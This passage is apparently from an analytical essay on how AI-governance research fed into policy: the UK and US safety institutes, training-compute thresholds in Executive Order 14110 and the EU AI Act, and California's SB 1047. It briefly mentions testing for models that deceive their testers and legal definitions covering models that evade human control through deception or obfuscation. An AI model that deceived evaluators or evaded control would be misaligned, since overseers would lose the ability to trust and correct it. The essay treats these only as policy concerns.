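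His list was concrete by the field's standards. He wanted export controls on the most capable models, security features in advanced chips, a register of those chips, and licences for large clusters of them. Developers would need a licence to build a frontier model, and would have to protect it from theft and let an independent auditor test it. The government would fund research on making AI safe and understandable, and on information security. Companies could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, but would have to report certain incidents and would face clearer liability for harm. Large data centres would have a way to shut down quickly.

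But consider how much remained to do on the first of these. Muehlhauser suggested that export controls might cover any model trained with as much computation as $1 billion could buy at the time. A drafter would have to turn that into a number an exporter could check and decide which agency runs the scheme. It would also be necessary to say whether a modified copy of a model counts. (Executive Order 14110 did put a number on a threshold, for reporting rather than exports, six months later.)

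Two years earlier, Muehlhauser had written that clearly good goals were hard to find. He now had twelve tentative ones, though he warned that any of them might do net harm. He published them because "many people" had been asking, but did not say whether any were officials. Nearly five months after ChatGPT came out, he was still looking for people to develop the ideas or argue for them, and his post ended with a form for readers who had the skills or money to help.

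Soon afterwards, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited comments on national AI priorities. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that frontier developers assess risks, bring in outside experts, follow shared guidelines on deployment, keep watching for new information and meet cybersecurity standards. It also acknowledged that defining which models to cover was hard. This was a reasonable answer to a request for priorities, but it lacked the clause a legislator would need most, one specifying who must comply.

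### From a 2021 paper to the safety institutes

Whittlestone and Clark's proposal is the most favourable example from the period, because two governments later built something very similar. Jess Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic.

Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments kept being surprised by AI because they had no steady supply of information about it. Officials mostly convened experts when something came up, which was too slow. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure AI systems (gather information that reduces a specific uncertainty) and then monitor them (repeat the measurement so that changes show up).

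They modelled their proposal on the testing of face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems worked less well for some combinations of gender and skin type. A year later NIST tested more than a hundred systems and published an extra 1,200 pages of analysis. A government could run such tests continuously and also track capabilities still in research. It could compare progress on a standard image-recognition test with progress on harder versions, to see whether systems were becoming more reliable or only better at the usual test. If research on offensive hacking jumped, it could spend more on cyber defence.

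Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the objectives and keep the core tools, even if they paid outsiders for some of this work. This would tie the results to actual decisions and train civil servants whom other departments could consult. Fifteen months before ChatGPT appeared, they predicted that companies would otherwise fund measurement to suit themselves, and that products would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried lawmaking.

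Several people link the paper to the British institute. When the paper was new, Matt Clifford, a technology investor, interviewed the two people who wrote it on his podcast. In 2023 he was the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit and sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Anyone claiming that the paper had conceptual use can therefore point to a specific person and date, but the interview doesn't show that he acted on what he heard, and he knew many other people who were thinking about AI.

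In 2023 Whittlestone and Nikhil Mulani wrote GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. It suggested a voluntary pilot in which companies would report some new models' test results and computing requirements to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence before and during deployment.

The closest documentary link is an essay of 5 July 2023, *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023), which thanked Whittlestone for feedback. Clark ranked the taskforce's possible tasks. He put first the ability to run frontier models itself, mostly through the companies' ordinary programming interfaces. Next came developing tests for misuse, including misuse that only a government with classified information could judge, and for models that deceive their testers. Studies of wider social effects, regular reports on the field and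 ideas for regulation ranked lower, and grants came last. He also proposed a staff of 15 to 20 people, most of them engineers and researchers.

This was about as close as anyone outside government had come to a ready-made proposal. It was also on time, perhaps because Clark had already spent at least two years on the question. He wrote it on paternity leave, and it expressed his own views, not Anthropic's.

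Clark's essay cannot have led the government to create the taskforce, which already had its budget and chair when the essay came out. At most it could have shaped what the taskforce did. Ministers talked a good deal about building national capability in AI when they announced the taskforce in April, but by November its successor was mainly testing other people's models for danger. The essay came out between those dates, but Hogarth had called for slowing the race to build very powerful AI before he became chair, so the change of direction may well have begun with his appointment.

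The idea was widely shared by the summer of 2023 and could also have come from other sources. The AI Council's *Foundation models policy paper* urged the government to build national capability, partly to test rigorously what the models could do and where they failed. As an official advisory committee, the council had a more direct route to ministers than an academic preprint did. *Keeping an eye on AI*, published that July by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, set out how government might monitor AI, including foundation models.

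*Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* proposed the much more drastic step of moving AI systems from private firms to a highly secure facility under multinational supervision. The government chose an approach much closer to Clark's, but it might have done so without reading either proposal, since testing models with the companies' consent is far easier for a government to do.

The institutes also differ from the 2021 paper's proposal in their access to companies' systems. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access and said that governments would see only what an ordinary customer sees. But much of the institutes' value has come from testing models before customers can use them. Clark did include testing before release in his 2023 essay, so either he had changed his mind or the technology had changed the problem.

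The paper's link to the American decision is weaker. In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the agency whose face-recognition tests Whittlestone and Clark had praised. But NIST's job is measurement, and a president who wanted AI systems tested would probably have chosen it anyway. In both countries, the paper's influence on the decision is still conjecture.

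Both institutes outlived the governments that founded them, though under other names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security, and it still tests the leading companies' models, some of them before release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on security risks, voluntary standards and helping American industry. Companies have given both bodies access through voluntary agreements, so the institutes are not an example of research leading to a binding duty. In 2026 Clark was still arguing in his newsletter, Import AI, that better measurement was the simple policy that works.

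### Leicht's case that advocates did too much

According to jamesw, the problem was that too little was ready. Anton Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also worked for the AI policy think tank KIRA, thought instead that advocates had tried to push too much through. In December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's election, Leicht (2024) wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the window that opened with ChatGPT had been too small for people's ambitions.

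In his view, California's SB 1047 had failed, the executive order was in danger, and the EU's AI Act had passed but had used up goodwill and left the French government hostile to safety efforts. Only the results in Britain looked secure. He doubted that advocacy had made comprehensive safety legislation much more likely to pass by 2028. Advocates had raised awareness, but he expected medium-sized harms to do that anyway.

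Part of Leicht's argument is that things that don't exist yet are hard to regulate. To justify strict rules, advocates had to describe frightening possibilities. They usually hedged carefully, but their caveats got lost in short meetings and press coverage. His example was AI-assisted bioterrorism. Some decision-makers came away thinking it was imminent, and the advocates lost credibility when studies found that the models of the day offered limited help.

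Later events weakened Leicht's example. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI began adding safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would give meaningful help with biological weapons. The warnings now look early rather than false. Still, as Leicht worried, an official who felt misled in 2024 may have stopped listening.

He also thought that such laws burden companies with paperwork at once, while the public benefits only later, through protection from something that has not yet happened. This makes it easy to organise opponents, and once they know one another and have tried out their arguments, they can reassemble quickly for the next bill. In California, many kept opposing the bill even after its supporters made real concessions.

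Alliances also did damage. In Brussels, safety advocates had mainly wanted rules for general-purpose models, but to save the AI Act they ended up on the same side as a broad coalition whose other demands industry and right-wing parties disliked. Some people hoped that radical proposals would make moderate ones look reasonable, but Trevor Levin, commenting as tlevin on the Effective Altruism Forum by May 2024, had feared that they made the proposers and their allies look unreasonable instead. He said he knew of little systematic evidence either way.

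Leicht does not have much evidence either. He did not survey officials about whom they trusted, and any bill that threatened somebody's revenue would probably have met opposition whenever it came. Waiting helps only if a later bill has an advantage that an earlier one lacks. Leicht thought it would, because visible harm makes a safety law harder to dismiss as partisan. The history of CIRCIA gives this view some support.

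He thought advocates should have used the window to build institutions, above all the safety institutes. These were politically easy to set up, since they gave industry few duties to object to, and they gained expertise and a reputation that would give them influence later. When they ran into trouble, he blamed their association with more contentious policy. The later changes to the American institute fit this explanation fairly well, since it had been set up alongside an executive order that Trump had promised to repeal. The changes also show that a new administration can redirect an institution without a statutory basis.

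Leicht acknowledged that his advice holds only if risks grow smoothly enough for smaller accidents to give warning and open later policy windows. If AI can jump from fairly harmless to catastrophic without serious warning, 2023 may have been the only chance, and there is no point in saving credibility for later. He granted that serious scholars hold this view, and that on their assumptions advocates should if anything have gone "more all in".

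Clark's view gives another reason to doubt that waiting is safe. He thought governments had only a limited time to build their own expertise before companies captured them, which would make later policy windows harder to use even if AI improved gradually. Like Leicht, he wanted a competent public body, but he thought the need was much more urgent.

The two criticisms of the period conflict less than they seem to, because jamesw also doubted that governments should have regulated right after ChatGPT. If Leicht's condition holds, the shortage of drafted bills in 2023 did limited harm, provided somebody wrote the bills before the next opportunity. If it doesn't hold, the shortage may have done great harm. Leicht has come to put more weight on preparation, and in January 2026 he subtitled an essay on the next phases of AI politics "Narrow windows worth preparing for". He still did not favor sweeping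 measures, and in March he called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics".

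## Training-compute thresholds: from research papers to law

Defenders of early AI governance research tend to cite the compute threshold as an idea that went from papers into law. It is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^26 operations in October 2023, and Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets another at 10^25. If research led officials to adopt these numbers, this would be the field's clearest case of instrumental use. But officials may have just needed a number quickly, and might have chosen a similar one without the research.

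### How to count training compute

The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers train a language model by showing it text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

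training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

Meta published both inputs for the largest version of Llama 3, which it released in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

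6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. GPT-3, OpenAI's best model of 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), far below both thresholds.

This total is different from a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. News reports sometimes confuse the two, as did *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press article that KSL reprinted in 2024. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at full speed for a week. At that rate, about 20,000 of these chips would need half a year to reach 10^26 operations. In practice they would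 need longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

People also disagree about which computation to count. The AI Act counts all the computation a developer uses to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples) and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They argued that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that other companies often fine-tune the same model again, so regulators would have to keep remeasuring.

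### What each line triggered

Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act. The order set interim training-compute thresholds for reporting that applied until Commerce defined its own (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023).

| Line | What it covered | What it triggered |
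|---|---|---|
| US, 10^26 operations | Any model | Reports on current and planned training, on security, on who holds the finished model, and on the results of safety tests |
| US, 10^23 operations | Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | The same reports |
| US, 10^20 operations per second | Large computing clusters in one data centre | A report of the cluster's existence, location and total power |
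| EU, 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose models | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, work to assess and reduce systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |

Until the government issued its own guidance on testing, the order's reporting rules required companies to share any results they had on whether a model could copy itself, influence events, find and exploit software flaws, or help someone make biological weapons. The rules did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model, or require companies to run particular tests.

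The lower threshold for biology covers models that learn from data such as DNA or protein sequences, which can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describe a drug-discovery tool that researchers told to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. They also note that an inspector may struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

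The cluster threshold is consistent with the main threshold. A cluster performing 10^20 operations per second could in theory reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission can change this threshold, and it can also designate a model below it that is equally capable or influential. The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one and carries heavier duties. It already covered models on the market, such as GPT-4, while the American threshold was meant for the next generation of models.

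### Compute research from 2018 to 2022

Researchers had been writing about compute for more than five years by then. In March 2018 Tim Hwang published a paper on computing power and the social impact of AI. Two months later OpenAI published the estimate of growth in training compute that Dafoe cited in his agenda. In January 2020 another OpenAI team published scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. These laws gave people a reason to treat compute as a rough guide to what a model could do.

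In April 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained what AI chips are and why they matter for policy. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues compiled the training compute of many well-known systems. Several of these researchers later founded Epoch AI, a research group that still maintains such estimates. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The policy treated computing power as a point of control, but it set limits on chips and did not require anyone to calculate the compute used to train a model.

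By the end of 2022, then, an official could have found a unit, a way to estimate it and an argument for why it mattered. Proposals to use it as a legal trigger came mostly in 2023, and Pistillo and colleagues list many of them with dates:

- 22 May: OpenAI suggests that a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, could be a starting point for governing superintelligence.
- 25 May: Microsoft writes that a compute threshold may be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate.
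- July: a group of 24 researchers, lawyers and company staff publishes *Frontier AI Regulation*.
- 12 July: Gillian Hadfield and colleagues propose a national registry for large AI models.
- 29 September: Sarah Bauerle Danzman and colleagues recommend a threshold in a comment to the US Treasury on investment in China.
- 20 October: Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that cloud companies check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of compute.
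- 30 October: Biden signs the order.

Two companies with an interest in the rules proposed the idea more than a month before the researchers' best-known paper appeared, so the paper can't have introduced it to policymakers in Washington.

### Whether the July 2023 paper names a figure

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) mention 10^26 FLOP only as an example, in an appendix. They write that a regulator deciding in advance which models might turn out to be dangerous could take a simple approach and cover any broadly trained model above some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP. A page later they suggest exempting models below "(say)" the same figure. They estimated that this much compute would cost roughly $100 million or more.

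They introduce these options by admitting that they have no "definite recommendation". They also consider a threshold that falls over time by a formula as algorithms improve, and one that covers only models more capable than those already known to be safe. In the main text they concede that their definition isn't precise enough for a regulation. By the standard of the previous section, this was an idea with a specific number, still some way from a proposal that policymakers could use as written.

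The date is also a problem, because these passages appear in a revision of 7 November 2023, eight days after the order. To prove that the researchers had the number first, someone would need to find it in the July version. But the passage does not mention the order, which would be strange if the researchers had taken the figure from it.

The wording is more revealing than the number. Anderljung and colleagues list four examples of dangerous capabilities: letting a non-expert design biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation, causing catastrophic harm through hacking, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" lists three: lowering the barrier for non-experts to make such weapons, enabling powerful hacking, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".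 The definition omits disinformation but lists the other three in the same sequence, and the last is almost word for word the same.

The shared phrase is distinctive, which makes it better evidence of a connection than the dates alone. Someone who worked on the order probably had the paper or a related text. However, the paper's November revision may have borrowed the phrase from the order, or both may have taken it from an earlier document.

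But the match is weak evidence of where 10^26 came from. The order's 10^23 threshold for biology models also departs from the paper. Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models out of their definition and thought more targeted rules would suit them better, so that threshold must have come from another source.

### Who could have carried it to the White House

Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI developer (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere). Another author, Kevin Wolf, was a lawyer who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama. This makes it hard to separate the research from industry, since some of the same people wrote the papers and advised the companies.

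The paper's author list also bears on Dafoe's claims for field-building. It includes three people he thanked in his 2018 agenda, Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage, who were all at OpenAI by the time it was published. So the Oxford group had trained, or at least gathered, people who wrote a paper that someone in government seems to have used. But those three wrote it while working at a company it proposed to regulate, which a funder of public-interest research probably would not have intended.

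The most direct account of what happened inside the White House comes from Politico, which reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, had played a key role in drafting the order and had pushed for its reporting requirements on the most powerful models. Politico cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. It also reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. If this account is right, the idea reached the order through an organisation that officials had worked with for decades, which is closer to how the Solarium Commission worked than to a university institute posting a paper online.

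Some officials had also done related research. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI when Biden signed the order, had written *The AI Triad* at CSET in 2020 to teach policymakers to think of machine learning in terms of algorithms, data and computing power. Khan, who had written about chips, went on to work at the National Security Council and then the Commerce Department, which had to administer the thresholds.

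Defenders can give names, dates and offices in this case, which is rarely possible for claims of conceptual use. But they have no comparison with a colleague who lacked this background. CSET's record supports funding people who study AI policy. It is weak evidence about the value of long lists of open questions, partly because CSET wrote for Washington from the beginning.

Another resemblance shows how easy it is to overestimate a paper's influence. The order told Commerce to make American cloud companies report when foreign customers train very large models, and to have resellers verify who those customers are. These requirements closely resemble Egan and Heim's proposal, but it was published only ten days earlier, and the order itself traces the provisions to a January 2021 executive order on malicious hacking.

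### Whether officials would have found a number anyway

According to the rival account, anyone drafting such a rule needs something measurable, and compute was the obvious choice. An official who wants to cover only the most capable models, and to hear about them before training ends, can't rely on test results or the number of users, because both come too late. A parameter count is easy to get, and the order's definition did require "at least tens of billions" of parameters, but the count doesn't reflect how much data the model learned from. Cost is another possible measure, though prices change. Developers already budget their training runs in FLOP.

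KSL quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. He said the FLOP number was "by general consensus" the best measure available. If there was such a consensus, no particular paper was necessary.

The figures themselves are not distinctive either. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts 10^26 at roughly five times the compute behind GPT-4. Working from the same estimates, an official who wanted a round number just above every existing model would choose 10^26, the American threshold, and one who wanted to include the best existing models would choose 10^25, the European threshold.

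OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders estimated it with methods that Epoch AI and others had developed. The belief that more compute makes models more capable also came from research, much of it done by companies. Without this work, officials would probably still have set a threshold, perhaps in dollars or parameters. It seems fair to credit the research literature with the choice of unit and to leave open who chose the number.

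There is less evidence about where the EU's threshold came from. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no compute threshold, and negotiators added one in the last months of 2023. They reached their deal less than six weeks after Biden signed his order, so they could have adapted the American threshold. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, treat computation as a rough approximation of a model's capabilities. Researchers had made that argument, but so had Microsoft, and the Act cites no paper for the number.

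### The justification came afterwards

Some work that people now cite in favour of thresholds came out too late to influence either decision. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry and others, came out in February 2024. It explains at length why compute is a good lever for regulation, but describes many of its own mechanisms as "sketches of possible directions". Heim and Koessler followed in May, and Pistillo and colleagues in November.

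Heim and Koessler called the literature on compute thresholds "relatively scarce" even though regulators were relying on such thresholds more and more. They could name only four works that suggested using them, two of which appeared after the order. An official in September 2023 would have wanted to know where to set a threshold, when to change it, what it should trigger and how to measure compute. The first full treatments of these questions came six months to a year later.

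The complaint that research was too slow is partly correct, because the general idea of thresholds arrived in time but the analysis needed to make it usable came late. Jason Green-Lowe has since ranked debates about thresholds as remote from policy, and the timing gives him some support. Still, both governments gave an agency the power to revise the threshold, and an agency doing so would have had much more research to draw on than the original drafters did.

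### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), Sara Hooker argued that thresholds in their existing form, including those in Biden's order and the AI Act, were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker ran the non-profit research lab of Cohere, a company that sells language models. She was also one of 24 people listed as authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, although, according to the paper, a listed author need not endorse all of it.

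She argued that no policy with a threshold included a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another figure, and that no one could have given one, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. A threshold that is too low burdens many harmless models, and one that is too high has no practical effect. No model in use at the time met the American criterion, so she thought governments were assigning scarce staff to hypothetical future risks while existing models already did harm.

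Hooker also doubted that compute tracks capability well enough. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation during use can all improve a model without a larger training run. Small models now routinely beat much bigger ones. Her example was Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B.

That example compares parameters, while the laws' thresholds are in operations. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, which gives 7.2 × 10^23. Llama 3 8B, the better model, therefore used about a fifth of the compute. Both are well below 10^25, so neither law would have covered either of them. The comparison shows that the compute needed for a given ability falls quickly, but not that the most capable models of a given year take little compute to train.

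Finally, she warned that the rules left room for manipulation because they did not specify how to count compute. She proposed a threshold that moves each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. Cohere presented the argument to policymakers in a shorter primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*. Most papers in the field get less effort to reach policymakers, though Cohere sells models and has its own reasons for making that effort.

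Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed what thresholds do. They thought regulators should use compute as an initial filter to choose the few models that need closer study, such as tests of what a model can do. That study would then determine which safeguards each model needs. A filter has to be cheap, hard to evade and available before training, and they thought no other measure met these conditions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) draws the same distinction, calling compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and advising against using it directly in high-stakes decisions.

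*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that a mistake does little harm if the only duty is to register a model, and that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, was more worried about the consequences. On a podcast in 2024, he wondered what would happen if curing cancer took 10^26 FLOP.

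Both sides want thresholds that change and other measures alongside compute. Their disagreement depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. The filter argument works well for the American order, which mostly required companies to provide information. It works less well for the EU, where crossing the threshold brings continuing obligations, although the Commission can correct some of the errors by designating other models. Hooker's complaint that nobody had justified the numbers still stands in both cases, because defending compute as a measure does not justify a particular exponent, such as 25.

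### How the measure has aged

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued more plainly for thresholds on the grounds that the frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was an important exception. Epoch AI concluded that it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI had apparently found that it could gain more from extra training on a smaller model after the main run than from a bigger main run. A threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the stronger model. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary and thought that GPT-6 would probably use more.

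This also weakens Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run. That advice was reasonable when later stages added about 1% more compute, but developers have since shifted much more of their computation to those stages. The EU's broader method of counting suits current practice better.

Computation during use is harder to deal with. A model can produce better answers if it works on a problem for longer, so a user with enough chips can get better performance from a model than its training compute would suggest. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this "threatens to break" the whole approach. A rule that counted such use would depend on what each customer does with a model, which a developer could not know in advance. The effect is limited, however, because gains tend to level off until researchers find ways to use the additional computation.

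Better algorithms also weaken any fixed threshold, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the most widely discussed threat to compute-based rules. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* includes one estimate that improved algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held from October 2023 to October 2026, a developer could now match the results of an earlier 10^26 FLOP training run with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

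The number of models above the thresholds is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. This growth gives regulators a reason to raise the threshold, to keep their workload manageable, even though more efficient algorithms give them a reason to lower it.

### The revocation, and what outlasted it

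Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule the previous September but never finalized it.

Four weeks later, on 17 February, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was the first model above 10^26 FLOP. Ten days later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI also places above that threshold. Outside estimates suggest that no company released a model over the American threshold while it was in force.

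The threshold may still have had some effect. The order also covered planned and current training, and xAI must have done much of its work on Grok 3 before the revocation. In January 2024 the White House said that Commerce had begun to require such reports. But the government did not publish any, so outsiders can't tell what officials learned from them or whether they used the information.

The order's compute threshold remained in export policy for a while after the order itself ended. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which put export controls on the most capable closed models and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The first item on Muehlhauser's April 2023 list was a similar proposal. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025. California and New York also use 10^26 in their laws on frontier developers, and the EU's own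 threshold began to apply to developers of new models in August 2025.

A less famous threshold has the best claim to have answered a question officials asked. In August 2023 the Treasury invited comments on its plan to restrict American investment in Chinese technology, and Bauerle Danzman and colleagues replied, recommending a compute threshold. The following year Treasury proposed several figures and asked for comments again, and they sent a second reply. The final rule bans certain investments in companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological. Other people commented too, and Treasury could have copied the idea from Biden's AI order, so the letters may not have been decisive. The rule took effect on 2 January 2025 and stayed in place when Trump revoked Biden's order eighteen days later.

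## State laws on frontier AI developers

A compute threshold determines only which models a law covers. Legislators also have to decide what the developers of those models must do, and *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that mentions 10^26 operations as an example, mostly addresses that question. California enacted the first state law imposing such requirements in September 2025, more than two years after the paper, followed by New York in December and Illinois in July 2026.

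### What the 2023 paper proposed

Anderljung and colleagues identified three difficulties with the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, nobody can reliably prevent misuse after release, and other people may soon copy or steal the models. They concluded that regulation had to begin before release and proposed building it on safety standards, visibility for regulators, and enforcement.

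Developers, academics and consumer representatives would work out the standards together, and governments could later make them compulsory. In the meantime, governments would help create an industry of independent testers and auditors. Regulators would use disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protections to learn what companies were building. Enforcement could start with voluntary certification. A stricter version would let a regulator fine companies, name offenders publicly or bar them from the market.

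The strongest form of enforcement was licensing. A deployment licence would require a company to show that it had met the standards before releasing a model widely, much as a drug company has to test a drug before selling it. A development licence would apply earlier and could require, for example, good security against theft. Anderljung and colleagues compared development licences to the American rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. They thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023, and would have kept it for cases where there was evidence of large-scale danger and weaker rules looked inadequate.

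They also sketched the first standards. A developer would test a model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably people could control it, have outside experts check the work, and base its release decision on the results. If the results were unclear, it might watch the model closely for a year. If only some uses were dangerous, it could add safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If it could not reduce a model's severe risks, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it. Because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment after release, perhaps every three months.

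The paper by Anderljung and colleagues is far more concrete than Dafoe's agenda. A legislative drafter could have taken the headings of a bill from it but would still have had to write nearly all of the clauses. Anderljung and colleagues declined to say which agency should be in charge, and they set no penalties.

### The objections to licensing

Critics focused on the licence. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had given Anderljung and colleagues feedback and published a long reply within days, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model's safety before release, just as a computer maker can't guarantee what buyers will do with its computers. A strict licence would therefore end the open release of powerful models. Only governments and a few companies would keep full access, which Howard considered a serious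 danger in itself. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a more practical objection in June 2023, shortly after Sam Altman called for licences. They expected the cost of building a model of any given ability to keep falling, and thought a licensing authority would soon be unable to find everyone it was supposed to license. They also thought licences would protect the largest companies from competition.

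Anderljung and colleagues conceded much of this in the paper. They warned that hasty rules could lock in immature practices, slow safety research and strengthen established companies, and that a regulator without enough experts might come under the industry's influence.

Howard's argument is strong against licences but much weaker against disclosure requirements, because a company that has to publish its safety plan and report its accidents can still release whatever it likes. Over the next three years, state legislators moved roughly toward disclosure requirements, although the first attempt was much stricter.

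### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and a full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, which in California means they helped write and lobby for it. They were Economic Security California Action, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research non-profit.

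Advocates and a willing legislator therefore produced a bill on the same subject about seven months after *Frontier AI Regulation* came out. They may have drawn on the paper, but several of the bill's provisions, including the threshold, could just as well have come from President Biden's executive order, which came out three months before the bill.

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A developer had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer would judge this risk itself rather than apply for a licence, and the attorney general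 could sue a developer that judged wrongly.

In August 2024 Wiener weakened the bill, partly in response to proposals from Anthropic. He dropped a planned regulatory agency, leaving only a small state board, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who thought it would hurt academic research and open models.

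Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), he wrote that a key question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on "the system's actual risks". He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He was willing for California to act without Congress, but said its rules had to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

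So Newsom did what critics of research agendas often say officials never do. He specified the research he wanted.

### The report the governor ordered

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced three advisers: Li, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He asked for an evidence-based analysis of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks, and for workable safeguards. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, took public comments, and finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The draft took less than six months and the whole project less than nine.

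The group reviewed existing evidence and looked at how governments had handled earlier technologies, but did not run experiments on models. Tobacco and oil companies, for instance, had known more about the harm from their products than they told the public, which is an argument for making AI companies disclose what they know.

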